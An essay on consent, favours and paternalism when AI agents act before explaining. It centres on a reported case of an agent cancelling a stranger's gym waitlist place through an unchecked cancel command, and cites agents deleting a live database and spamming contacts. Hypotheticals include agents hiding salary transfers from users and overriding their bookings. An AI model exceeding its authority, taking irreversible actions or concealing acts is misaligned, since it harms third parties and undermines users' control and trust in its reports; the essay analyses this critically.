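# Responsibility and Consent When an AI Acts for Someone Without Explaining First

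## AI agents that act before they explain

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. People use these agents to answer email, manage calendars, book tables and buy things. An agent can take dozens of actions in the time its user needs to read one message, so the user often learns what it did, and how, only after it has finished. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long discussed people who act for others without asking, such as the neighbour who mends a leaking roof while the owner is abroad. Their ideas about consent, authority and blame were developed for humans, but they are the natural starting point for AI agents too.

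### A gym booking in Melbourne

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man's AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The man, Andrew Bird of Melbourne, wanted a spot in an often overbooked pilates class, as Tidy reported for the BBC in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates* (2026). Bird works in the AI business and was using OpenClaw, which Willison (2026) defines as an open-source agent tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging apps. OpenClaw needs a separate language model, and Bird had chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He gave his instructions over WhatsApp. He had already used the agent for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to the BBC's account, which Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* reprints.

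Bird asked the agent to book a gym class. Minutes later, it reported a way to reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, and that Bird was now third.

Bird told the agent to undo this, but it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains why in most detail. Other programs reach the gym's booking software through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands such as "create a reservation" or "cancel a reservation". The software checked that commands to make a reservation or join a waiting list came from the account of the person concerned, but it did not check this for cancellations. The agent could therefore take the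 stranger off the list but not put them back, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the end. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the apology that followed, "I should have been more careful". Bird then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw. It sent him a draft of the email for approval, and he approved it.

For all this Bird gained one place. So did the people in second and third position, since everybody behind the missing person moved up.

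Bird published his own account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, before ABC did. He writes that he gave the agent permission to book gym classes, that it handled the job, and then "it kept going." The episode made the announcement of Mythos, another Anthropic model, more vivid to him. In his account, the agent received one request and continued after completing it. ABC's account includes a second request in the middle, a question about the waiting list that was about getting ahead of other people. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, lists both accounts and dates the event to 30 April 2026. Its summary omits the question and describes the agent finding both flaws while trying to book and removing the gym-goer while testing.

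The retellings of ABC's story also disagree about the order of events and about whether the agent booked Bird into the far-off classes. The Next Web puts the cancellation before Bird's question about the waiting list, so that the agent had already done what he was about to ask for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after, as do the BBC, Tom's Hardware and The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*. All five retell the same ABC story, so the four-to-one majority is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent's message, which told Bird he had moved up "already", fits either order. Axios and the BBC report that the agent booked Bird into the far-off classes, while Tom's Hardware says it only offered him the option, which would have left the decision with him.

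Nearly everything known about the case comes from Bird and from the WhatsApp messages that ABC quoted. Bird has deleted his post without giving a reason and declined to speak to the BBC. The software company told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, Anthropic did not respond, and some online readers have doubted the whole story. It is best to treat the story as a plausible report from one participant. The flaw it describes is ordinary, and it would raise the same questions even if some of the details turned out to be wrong.

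### Who the parties are

Four roles recur whenever an AI agent acts for someone. The user is the person it acts for, here Bird. The developer builds the AI system. This case had at least two developers, because Anthropic made the model and Peter Steinberger began the OpenClaw project, which The Next Web stresses is not an Anthropic product. The deployer puts the system into service. With a commercial assistant that is usually a company, but Bird set up OpenClaw for himself, so the AI Incident Database lists him as a deployer. A third party is anyone else the act affects, here the person who lost first place, the gym, the company behind the booking software, and the other people in the queue.

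The case is a little unusual because Bird was both user and deployer. Unlike someone who opens a shopping assistant on a retailer's website, he had chosen the model and the tools it could reach. He also knew more about such systems than most users do.

### How an agent comes to a plan

NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* describes an AI agent as combining a chatbot's ability to answer questions with tools that let it plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The agent mostly plans as it works. The software around the language model sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then produces text that names a tool and what to do with it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model produces the next step based on that result. This repeats until the model produces a closing message to the user. Some agents write a plan at the start,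 but they revise it as results come in.

When Bird asked his question, there was probably not yet a plan that the agent could have explained. An agent cannot know that the cancel command lacks a check until it has tried the command. Bird's agent could still have explained after the model produced the step "cancel this person's reservation" and before the software ran it. Holding a step until the user approves it is not technically difficult. Loh built an OpenClaw bot that books badminton courts in the few minutes after they are released each night, and it shows the venue, date and time for confirmation before it uses the browser. His bot has an easier job, since it follows the same known steps every time and its user can approve them in advance.

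The agent described the cancellation as a test, which is somewhat doubtful. On a live booking system, the only way to test whether one can cancel a stranger's reservation is to cancel it. A software engineer would normally run such a test on an account made for the purpose.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not explicitly outline. This is a fair warning but too broad as a definition, because no user spells out every click, and an agent that did only what its instructions outlined would be of little use. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* lists tasks that people hand over to their agents, including sending emails, summarising inboxes, managing calendars and checking in for flights. Each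 of these involves many small acts that the agent does not announce, so a definition needs to distinguish routine unannounced acts from rogue ones.

### Four kinds of unannounced act

An agent may do what a user asked by means the user did not choose. For example, a user who expects to use ordinary post asks for a parcel to arrive by Friday, and the agent pays for a courier. This happens to some degree in nearly all delegated work, and people rarely mind unless the means causes an expense or harm they had no reason to expect. In *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Ticong (2026) reports an account from the founder of the software company PocketOS. He said that a coding agent doing routine development work for his business found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database along with its backups.

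An agent may also pursue a goal that nobody requested, for the user's benefit. Suppose a woman asks her agent to find an old invoice, and while searching her mail it cancels her subscription to a magazine she no longer reads. She may be pleased, but her request did not require the cancellation, so we cannot say that she chose the goal and left the details to the agent.

An agent may also deliberately withhold its plan, as friends do when they organise a surprise party. Suppose a user asks for help with saving, and the agent moves part of her salary into another account each month but leaves the transfers out of its summaries so that she will not stop them. An omission counts as deliberate withholding only if the agent had a plan, had a chance to mention it, and had a purpose in keeping quiet. A language model's purpose is hard to establish from outside, and a user who notices that a transfer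 is missing from a summary may be unable to tell concealment from a poor summary.

Finally, a single act may fall under a general permission. Wang, in *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, describes an agent that checks his new text messages every fifteen minutes. When he has offered somebody a meeting slot, it puts a hold on his calendar without asking. Once both sides have agreed and the time and place are set, it drafts an invitation and asks whether he wants to create it. Wang does not know about each hold beforehand, but he knows that holds will appear and what they will look like.

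Giving an agent access to an account is different from giving it general permission to act there. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, connected OpenClaw to his iMessage account, and it then sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, as well as messages to random contacts. Boyd had made the messages technically possible, but it would be odd to say that he had permitted them.

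The gym case does not fit under a single heading because the agent did several things. An ordinary booking within the gym's rules was a single act under a general permission. A booking months ahead, if the agent made one, was an unchosen means if Bird's request amounted to "get me into these classes", and an unrequested end if he only wanted a class that week. How to classify the cancellation depends largely on the disputed order of events. If Bird had already asked about the top of the list, the cancellation was an unchosen means to an end he had at least raised, although people disagree about how much such a question authorises. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026), which advises the Australian public on cyber security, likewise describes the cancellation as achieving the requested task in an unintended way that the user had not explicitly approved. In The Next Web's account, Bird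 had not yet asked, so the agent added the end itself. The first version has more support. Neither version involves a withheld plan, since the agent volunteered what it had done.

### Telling before, telling after, and not telling

When an agent explains beforehand what it will do and what that may cause, the user has time to object. If it reports this only afterwards, the user can no longer prevent the act by objecting, but can still try to reverse it, warn whoever it has harmed, or take away the agent's access. If the agent tells the user nothing, the user can do none of this unless they find out some other way.

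Bird got a good report afterwards. It came promptly and named both the act and the flaw that had made the act possible. It was inadequate only because the act could not be reversed, which suggests that the value of a later report depends heavily on what the user can still do with it. According to The Next Web, Graham Barlow of the magazine TechRadar responded to the case by ending every prompt with an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking first. ASD goes further and recommends that a human review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other people.

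The agent did ask for approval once that evening, when it showed Bird the email to the software company before sending it. Sending the email was much less risky than the agent's other action.

Whether someone "was told" must also be judged separately for each person. Bird was told afterwards, and so was the software company, if the email reached it. The person at the top of the list seems to have heard nothing, since The Next Web found no sign that anyone had made contact. Explaining to Bird first would have changed that only if he had passed the explanation on.

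### Two separate questions

Whether an AI agent does the user a favour by acting before it explains is a separate question from who is responsible for results the user did not choose. People tend to answer the two together, as if a favour excused its consequences or a bad outcome showed that there had been no favour.

If a friend moves your car to save you a parking fine and scrapes a stranger's car on the way, she has done you a favour, but her kindness to you does not excuse the damage to the stranger's car. Conversely, suppose a user writes a standing instruction that her agent should always book the cheapest room, and it books one that she cannot cancel and no longer needs. The agent carried out an order and did her no favour in any interesting sense, but the responsibility is still largely the user's.

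In the gym case, Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's place. If he had been delighted by the cancellation, the stranger's loss would have been the same, and we would still need to ask who should answer for it. If a court ordered Bird or Anthropic to compensate the stranger, which is uncertain under current Australian law, we still wouldn't know whether the agent had served Bird well or badly.

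Consent connects the two questions. If the agent had explained the removal beforehand and Bird had agreed, the agent would have been carrying out his decision, and much of the blame would have been his. His agreement still would not have helped the person at the top of the list, because that place was not his to give up.

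## When an act done for someone is a favour and when it is paternalism

When people say that an AI agent did its user a favour, they mean at least that it acted for the user. But "acting for someone" can describe several relations, and an agent can have one of them with its user without the others.

### Sake, interest and behalf

In *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Edlich and Vandieken compare two cases. In the first, Sally drops her pencil, perhaps without noticing, and John hands it back because he is a nice person and cares about her. In the second, Chris hands it back because he will soon ask her for a favour and wants her in a good mood. Both men act in Sally's interest, but only John acts for her sake, because acting for someone's sake depends on the motive.

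Acting on someone's behalf depends on standing, which is whatever entitles a person to do the act. A lawyer's signature on a contract binds the client only because the client had the power to sign and passed it on to the lawyer. Edlich and Vandieken hold that acting on another's behalf consists in using claims, duties or powers that derive from that person's. Often the actor takes the other's place, as lawyers and proxy voters do. While a lawyer has authority to negotiate, the client cannot negotiate directly without withdrawing that authority. Bystanders can also act on someone's behalf without taking her place. If Peter tries to steal Dominique's laptop while she is out of the room and her fellow students tell him to leave it, they are enforcing her claim to it, and she can still make her own demands when she returns.

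Caring about someone, benefiting them and acting with their authority can each occur without the other two. If a man talks his sister into a ruinous investment out of love for her, he acts for her sake, but he doesn't benefit her or act with her authority. Chris does Sally some good, but he neither cares about her nor acts with her authority. A lawyer who files a hopeless appeal because her client insists is acting on his behalf, even if she has no concern for him and the appeal does him no good. Edlich and Vandieken accept this last result and say that someone can act on another person's behalf and against their interests at the same time.

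An AI agent that sends email from its user's account or pays with her card looks most like a representative, since the email and the payment count as hers. But unlike the lawyer's client, she can usually log in and do the same things herself while the agent works. Permission to use the card does not show that a purchase was good for her, and an agent that exceeds its permissions may still benefit her.

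### Four conditions for a favour

The obvious condition for a favour is that it benefits the recipient, and the standards that count seem to be the recipient's own. Suppose a neighbour brings beef stew to a sick woman who has been a vegetarian for thirty years. He meant to do her a favour, but he has not done one, even if a doctor would recommend the stew. Now suppose a friend asks you for a lift to the casino. You think the casino is bad for him, but you drive him there, and he would naturally thank you for the favour. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a reason for this from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, who held that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits.

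It is more doubtful that a favour requires concern for the recipient. Most of us would probably say that Chris did Sally a favour, though she owes him rather less gratitude than she owes John, and many favours are done partly in the hope of a return. A favour can be done without affection, but the person doing it must aim to do the other some good, for whatever further reason. Chris had that aim. If a stranger's car breaks down in front of yours and you miss a train that later derails, the stranger has saved your life but hasn't done you a favour, because they weren't trying to do you any good.

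A favour must also be something the actor doesn't already owe. Repaying a loan on time is not a favour to the lender, and a waiter does customers no favour by bringing their meal. If the waiter stays after closing to look for a customer's scarf, the search is a favour even though he was paid for the evening. A friend who has agreed to feed your cat now owes it to you, but she did you a favour by agreeing.

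Under this condition, a train booking that a user requests from a commercial AI agent is not a favour, because it is the service she pays for. Between friends, by contrast, asking is the normal way to get a favour. The agent's acts that could be favours are mostly extras she didn't request, and her permission is weakest for those.

The remaining factor is the recipient's freedom to decline. If a driver waves away a man who wants to wash his windscreen at a red light, and the man washes it anyway, he has imposed on the driver even though the windscreen is now clean. But requiring a chance to refuse every time would be too strict. A neighbour who mends a leaking roof while the owner is abroad and unreachable is doing a favour, and so are friends who plan a surprise party. In both cases asking first would lose the benefit, because the rain would come in or the surprise would be spoiled. This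 exception needs a limit, since someone who expects a refusal can always say that asking would have lost the benefit. It should apply only when asking would lose the benefit for some reason other than the recipient saying no.

A favour is an act that is meant to benefit someone and does so by that person's own standards. The actor did not already owe it, and the recipient could refuse it or easily reverse it, unless asking first would have lost the benefit for some reason other than the recipient refusing. The definition leaves out third parties because a favour to one person can still wrong another. Even without considering the stranger, the gym cancellation does not meet this definition, because Bird told his agent to undo it and the agent could not.

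### Whether an AI can have the aim

If favours required John's kind of concern, we would have to settle whether an AI system can care about anyone, which nobody currently knows how to do. The weaker requirement is easier to assess. An agent told to find a cheap flight tries another site when the first one fails, compares prices and stops when it has a ticket. It aims at something its user wants, at least in the thin sense that a chess program aims at checkmate. Someone could reasonably object that this sense is too thin, because Chris, though selfish, understands that Sally has interests and chooses to serve them, while a program steering towards a result does neither.

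Even if we side with that objector, the favour is in most cases not the developer's. A developer trains a model to be useful to customers in general and does not know that a particular woman needs a particular invoice. Similarly, an umbrella maker does not do you a favour each time it rains. A programmer who gives away an open-source agent arguably does its users a favour, but the favour is the tool, and it would be strange to thank him separately for every restaurant table the agent books.

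A deployer who is not the user has a better claim to have done the user a favour. If a daughter sets up an agent for her elderly father and tells it to look for cheaper electricity, and it finds a tariff he likes, she has done him a favour through the agent, just as she would have by hiring an accountant. She had him in mind and knew roughly what would happen. The less she could foresee, the weaker her claim. If the agent also reorganises his photographs, which she never thought of, it is hard to credit her with that.

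When a person sets up an agent for herself and it does something useful that nobody planned, the benefit may not be a favour from anyone. This makes little practical difference, because she can still check whether the act did her good by her own standards and whether she could have refused it. Motive mainly affects whether gratitude makes sense.

### Gold from the sky

Even a large benefit may not justify an act that also does harm. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued this in a 1999 paper on the ethics of having children. Singh retells her best-known example in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*. A rich man wants to share his wealth with people on a nearby island, who do not need extra money. He can deliver it only from the air, so he drops a hundred cubes of gold bullion from a plane, taking care to avoid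 people but aware that a cube could maim or kill. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky.

Shiffrin can grant that Unlucky may be better off on the whole, because her point is about the kind of good he received. A rescuer may break a drowning woman's arm if there is no other way to pull her out, because the lesser harm prevents a greater one. The gold, by contrast, is a "pure benefit", an improvement that does not consist in removing or preventing harm. Shiffrin's other examples include a supernormal memory, twenty extra IQ points and the ability to drink immoderately without side effects. She expects us to agree that it would be wrong to break someone's arm without their consent to give them any of these.

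Shiffrin's account of harm supports the argument. She counts broken limbs, pain, disability and death as harms in themselves, so the rescuer both harms and benefits the woman. Many philosophers instead hold that you harm a person only if you leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On that view, Unlucky may not have been harmed if the gold is worth more than the arm, which seems wrong, since his arm was broken. Shiffrin also thinks that harm opens a gap between a person's life and what that person wills, and that choosing to undergo the harm can partly or wholly close it. This is why Unlucky could have taken the risk himself, but the rich man could not simply take it on his behalf.

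Singh turns the argument into the principle that one may knowingly do a person non-trivial harm without their consent only if one reasonably expects to save them from another harm, and only if the harm done is the smaller of the two. *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin 2012) uses the same asymmetry to criticise standard theories, which treat harms and benefits as mirror images although preventing harm seems to matter more than providing benefits that are often larger.

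The main reply is that we routinely impose burdens for the sake of pure benefits and see nothing wrong with it. Singh's example is parents who make a teenager stay in and study so that she can get into a good college and later a good job. If that is permissible, Shiffrin has drawn the class of permissible harms too narrowly. Singh answers that the size of the imposed harm matters most, and an evening indoors is much less harmful than a fracture. Parents also have an authority over their children that the rich man lacks over the islanders, and a poor education is arguably a harm to be prevented. The reply defeats a flat ban on unconsented burdens, but not Singh's principle, which concerns only non-trivial harm.

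The bioethicist David DeGrazia, also writing about having children, offers a different defence. He distinguishes imposing a harm on people from exposing them to one. One might say the rich man only exposed the islanders to falling gold. Singh replies that the missing consent is a problem either way. This seems right, since none of the islanders had agreed to stand under the plane. One could also argue that Unlucky would have agreed if asked, but that raises the separate problem of hypothetical consent.

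For AI agents, the principle separates acts that look similar in a log. An agent that freezes its user's card while a thief is using it inconveniences her to prevent a worse loss. An agent that moves her savings into shares because shares usually do better exposes her to a serious loss for the sake of a pure benefit, and this is the wrong sort of act even if the shares go up. A promise to refund losses doesn't justify it either. Singh similarly argues that when parents intend to make up for the burdens they impose, compensation may be good or even required, but it is doubtful that it makes the original act permissible. The principle doesn't cover trivial burdens, such as having to learn the layout of a new phone bill.

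The gold case also bears on third parties. Unlucky at least stood to gain from the flight that injured him. If benefiting a person does not justify harming them, it is hard to see how benefiting a user could justify harming a stranger who gains nothing.

### What paternalism is

Nobody would call the gold drop paternalistic in the ordinary sense, since the islanders had not made a choice that the rich man was correcting. Paternalism involves interference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin proposes three conditions for saying that one party acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something:

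1. The act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy.
2. The party acts without the other's consent.
3. The party acts only because it believes that this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Dworkin counts an act as done without consent even when the person has no idea what is going on and so neither consents nor refuses. A user whose agent has told her nothing is usually in this position. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include threats of bodily force, lying, and withholding information that the person has a right to have. He admits that other cases are difficult, such as whether a wife limits her husband's liberty when she hides her sleeping pills from him and he may be suicidal.

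Philosophers used to think of interference more narrowly. Dworkin's early paper *Paternalism* began from Mill's principle that only self-protection justifies interfering with anyone's liberty of action. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a working definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making and acts that are merely indifferent to the person's values or preferences. This wider definition suits AI agents better because they rarely stop anyone from moving about, but can easily settle a matter before the user knows there was something to decide.

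The standard illustration of soft and hard paternalism is Mill's bridge. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and in Dworkin's version we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist thinks we must let him. A hard paternalist thinks we may sometimes stop him even then. According to the glossary in Grill's *Paternalism* (2012), paternalism is hard when the choice is known to be voluntary enough to be genuinely the person's own.

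Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice for its user and finds that the bank details belong to a known fraudster. It holds the payment and tells her. This is the bridge again, and hardly anyone would object. If she replies that she knows about the warning and wants to pay, and the agent still refuses because it rates the payment as bad for her, the paternalism has become hard. (It might have other grounds for refusing, such as not wanting to fund a fraud, and then the refusal would not be paternalism.)

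It is reasonable to grab the man on the bridge because of the language barrier. If they shared a language and had a few seconds to spare, the soft paternalist would just warn him. An AI agent usually shares a language with its user and can reach her by phone at once, so soft paternalism normally justifies a pause and an explanation, but seldom a completed act. The exceptions are emergencies and users who temporarily cannot understand what the agent tells them.

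Soft paternalism can overlap with favours. If you take a drunk friend's car keys over his objections, he may well say the next morning that you did him a favour, and he may be right. His refusal did not count for much because he was in no condition to judge. The freedom to decline that a favour requires must therefore be the freedom of someone who knows the relevant facts and can weigh them. Hard paternalism overrides a refusal that does count, so it is not a favour even when it does good.

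### What is wrong with it

In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell argues that coercion, an old explanation for why people object to paternalism even when it is for their own good, cannot fully explain the objection, because a more coercive act is sometimes less objectionable. Similarly, an AI agent that quietly moves money between a person's own accounts uses no force, but the person may still object.

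Shiffrin argues, in a 2000 essay on unfair contracts, that a paternalist substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter properly under that person's control, because she regards her own as superior. This is broader than Dworkin's definition, because the motive need not be the person's good. If I take over planning your charity fundraiser because I think you will bungle it, I am being paternalistic by Shiffrin's definition even if I am thinking only of the charity, because the fundraiser was yours to run.

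Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, emphasises the paternalist's negative judgement that someone cannot effectively look after their own interests in the matter at hand. He thinks that acting on this judgement wrongs an adult by diminishing their standing as a free and equal person, though large enough benefits can outweigh the wrong. But the judgement may be true. People do forget deadlines and overspend, and since equal standing was never supposed to depend on being good with money, it is hard to see how acting on a well-founded belief about these failings could deny it.

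Cornell argues that paternalism is wrong because of what it expresses. It implies that the other person can't make good judgements for herself, and it is objectionable in the way that an insult is. He drops the requirement of a bad intention, which makes his account easier to apply to AI agents, because we don't have to find an intention in the machine. But insults normally come from somebody, and a user whose software overrules her may not feel that anyone has insulted her. She has better grounds for saying that someone has if the developer made overruling users a policy.

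Shiffrin's account fits AI agents best. Even if an agent is better than its user at choosing pensions and nobody feels insulted, changing her pension without asking is still objectionable because the choice was hers. Shiffrin's account needs one adjustment, because a user who hands a task to an agent wants it to use its own judgement on that task, and the agent does not override her by doing so. The objection applies only to decisions she kept for herself, and it is often unclear which those are.

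### Which unannounced acts are paternalistic

A single act under a general permission is the easiest of the four kinds of unannounced act to clear of paternalism. An act is paternalistic only if the person has not consented to it, and Wang lets his agent put holds on his calendar, so those holds are not paternalistic.

Using a means the user didn't choose is usually not paternalism either. An agent that pays for a courier when its user expected ordinary post may waste her money, but it is trying to do what she asked. It is paternalism if she asks for a night bus and the agent books a taxi because it judges the bus too dangerous for her. Dworkin calls it weak paternalism to interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. If the user cares more about safety than about the fare, booking the taxi is weak paternalism. If she knows the route and prefers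 to save the money, the agent has overridden a preference about how to live, which is much harder to defend.

Pursuing a goal the user didn't request is often paternalistic, though sometimes very mildly. An agent that cancels a subscription to a magazine its user no longer reads reverses her choice without her consent, for her benefit. If she had merely forgotten the subscription, the case is close to the bridge example, except that the agent could have asked her. If the agent had drafted the cancellation and left it for her to send, it would not have interfered with anything. Other unrequested acts, such as finding a lost receipt and putting it in the right folder, also involve no interference.

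Deliberately withholding a plan is the clearest case of paternalism, though there are exceptions. Friends who organise a surprise party hide their plan because telling the guest of honour would spoil it, and they assume that the guest would like a party. An agent that moves part of its user's salary into savings and leaves the transfers out of its summaries hides its plan because she would stop it. This meets all of Dworkin's conditions: the agent takes away her control of her money and the information she needs to regain it, without her consent and for her own good. It also fails as a favour, since asking her would have lost the benefit only because she would have said no.

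Concealing the transfers is worse than failing to mention them, even though the user is equally badly off at first, since in both cases the money moves and she has no chance to object. An agent that conceals the transfers has treated her likely objection as an obstacle to get around, whereas one that omits them may assume she would agree or would not care, and would stop if she said otherwise. The difference grows with time. If she discovers an omission, she can ask about it and expect a straight answer, but an agent that is hiding something has the same reason to hide it the next time she asks. Discovering concealment also makes her lose confidence in the agent's other summaries, including the accurate ones.

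Kantian philosophers, who hold that we must always respect other people's rational agency, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Dworkin notes that they already forbid lying and force, the main tools of paternalism. Leaving the transfers out of a summary that the user takes to be complete serves the same purpose as lying, though it is not quite a lie.

An omission can still be worse than a concealment. An agent that carelessly fails to mention that it has let her house insurance lapse does her a greater wrong than one that hides a two-dollar transfer. Concealment also does not always take away a choice. Dworkin mentions a physician who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when he drowned slowly in his car. The doctor may be wrong to lie, but the widow can no longer do anything for her husband. In the savings case, the saver has a decision to make every month, and the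 agent stays silent to keep her from making it. Other things being equal, then, hiding a plan to prevent an objection is worse than forgetting to mention it. The forgetful agent is also not paternalistic, because it did not leave her uninformed for her own good.

### The argument from a free benefit

Someone who defends an agent that acted first will often reason roughly like this:

1. The act benefits you.
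2. It costs you nothing.
3. You will be glad of it.
4. An act that benefits you, costs you nothing and leaves you glad is a favour to you.
5. So the act is a favour to you.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise that the act benefits you is false whenever the agent, like the neighbour with the stew, measures benefit by standards you do not share. Software can easily make this mistake if it has a record of your purchases but not your reasons for them. For example, it may cancel one of your two subscriptions to the same newspaper when the second was for your mother.

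The claim that an act costs you nothing is wrong more often than people notice, because they count only money. You can also lose the time it takes to undo the act, or your good name with the people it affected, since it was done in your name. Being exposed to a risk is a burden even if the harm never happens, as it was for every islander whom the gold missed. If Shiffrin is right about paternalism, being deprived of a decision that was yours is a loss too, even when the agent decides well. A defender could answer that some decisions are a nuisance and that people are happy to be rid of them. That is true of many users and many decisions, which is a good reason to find out which ones before acting.

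When the agent acts, it can only predict that you will be glad. That prediction can come true for bad reasons. The woman with the hidden savings may be delighted by her balance at the end of the year as long as she never learns how it got there. Whether a person's gladness can justify the act afterwards, if they know all the facts, is a larger question.

An act can benefit someone, have no drawbacks for them and leave them glad without being a favour, so the general premise is false even when the other three are true. A debtor who repays you on time leaves you richer and glad, but he owed you the money. A stranger whose breakdown kept you off a doomed train was not trying to help you. And someone who knows you want to decide something yourself, but secretly decides it for you, has not done you a favour even if they choose exactly what you would have chosen.

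Sometimes all the premises hold. Suppose an agent booking a train ticket notices that its user has a railcard and applies the discount without telling her first. She pays less for the same seat, gives up no choice she cared about, and can see the discount on the receipt. The only doubt is whether this is a favour or just competent booking, and she has no reason to care which.

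## Consent and what a prior explanation adds to it

If the train passenger had told her agent last month to apply any discount it could find, the agent would not have needed to ask about the railcard, because she would already have agreed. Consent can also matter when much more is at stake. A surgeon does a patient no wrong by operating with his consent, but the same operation, with the same result, would seriously wrong him if he had refused it.

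### A power over what others owe you

In *Consent*, Dougherty describes permissive consent as releasing people from duties. When you lend a friend your camera, you keep your property right and make an exception to it for one person and one kind of use. *The Scope of Consent* stresses that such exceptions are narrow. A woman who lets a man into her home has not thereby let anyone else in or allowed him to kiss her. She may say yes for any reason, including a whim or a wish to impress her boss, because the decision is hers, even if she makes it badly.

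Actual consent is permission a person has given, in words or by conduct. It is valid only under certain conditions, and medicine has developed the strictest version of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats "informed consent" as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary, and given by someone with the capacity to decide.

A person's capacity to consent depends on the decision. A person with dementia may be able to decide whether a neighbour can come in, but not whether to make a large investment. If she has an AI agent, her consent may be enough for it to order groceries but not to sell her shares, and software that shows her the same button for both gives her no protection.

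Consent must also be voluntary, so a man who signs a form under threat of death has not consented. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, points to milder pressures that could matter in European law, such as an interface that pushes people to click or a service they can use only through its assistant. She adds that an AI agent has no will of its own in law, so when it accepts an offer, the consent must be a person's, and mistake, fraud or duress can invalidate it as usual.

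### How much the person must know

Nobody knows everything about an act they permit. If you let a nurse take your blood, you probably don't know that the syringe came from Scotland, but your consent is still valid. *The Scope of Consent* dismisses the idea of "fully informed" consent as nonsense. A doctor has to disclose only material information. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose scheme is set out in Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent*, treat disclosure and the patient's understanding as separate elements of informed consent. They also distinguish deciding in favour of a plan from authorising it, which is useful for AI agents because a user may like her agent's proposal without wanting the agent to start on it.

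By one test, a fact is material if the person would have refused had she known it. *How not to think about deceptive sex* calls a concealed fact of this kind a "dealbreaker". But the test is too strict if applied to everything the person didn't know. *The Scope of Consent* describes a woman who agrees to casual sex with a man who, unknown to her, takes it as a commitment and then pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known, but she did consent. A better test for AI agents would also consider what information was available to the agent. An omission undermines consent if the agent had the fact or could easily have found it, and had reason to think it might change the user's answer.

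Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even if the person giving it doesn't understand everything that the person asking for it should disclose. This seems right for an adult who received a clear explanation and didn't bother to read it. But the agent must still explain. According to the Stanford entry, doctors who discover that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, however good the first explanation was.

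A person needs to know less to refuse something than to consent to it. A patient who turns down an operation because he has misunderstood the facts has still refused it, and under current medical practice nobody may force it on him. Similarly, a user who says "don't touch my calendar" has validly refused, even without knowing what the agent planned to do.

### Where consent to "sort out my trip" stops

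People consent to an act under a description. In the Stanford entry's example, a man lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer exam. If the physician makes the same movements for another purpose, the man has not consented to them. Any act has many true descriptions, but a person can decide about it only under the ones she has in mind. If every true description counted, a user who agreed to "a small change to your account" would have agreed to whatever the change turned out to be.

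Suppose Nadia is flying to Lisbon for four nights and tells her AI agent to "sort out my trip". She has already paid €400 for a twin room in a guesthouse. The agent cancels the room, loses €40 to a cancellation fee, and spends the remaining €360 on a one-bed room in a hotel with much better reviews. Nadia had picked the guesthouse because her sister lives next door, and she had promised the second bed to her friend Tom.

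Nadia consented to a goal, a well-organised trip. The scope of such an instruction depends on more than its wording, but on any reading she allowed the agent to do some things without checking with her, such as looking up trains from the airport.

It is much less clear that she consented to the plan. She had more or less asked for a better trip, and exchanging the rooms was an attempt to give her one. But the exchange also undid a choice she had made, and she had said nothing about undoing it. A person who wants a goal has not agreed to every means of reaching it. For example, asking a friend to help you lose weight does not give the friend permission to lock your fridge.

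Suppose the agent first writes that it can cancel the guesthouse and book a better hotel for the same total, and Nadia says yes. She has consented to the plan and to most of its steps, so she doesn't need to approve each form the agent fills in. But if the agent cancels the guesthouse before it has secured the hotel, Nadia may end up with neither, and the agent didn't warn her of that.

Asking her to approve each step might not help. If the software shows her "Cancel reservation 4471?", she could say yes without realising that the reservation is for the guesthouse or that the refund will be €40 short. She could consent to every step this way without knowing their combined effect.

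Consent is weakest for side effects. "For the same total" is true, but it leaves out the fee. Nadia might not have minded the fee, but she would have minded losing the room next to her sister, and the agent may have had no way of knowing this. A prior explanation informs the user and also gives her a chance to correct the agent. Even if the agent didn't know about her sister, Nadia would see the hotel's address, object, and tell it why.

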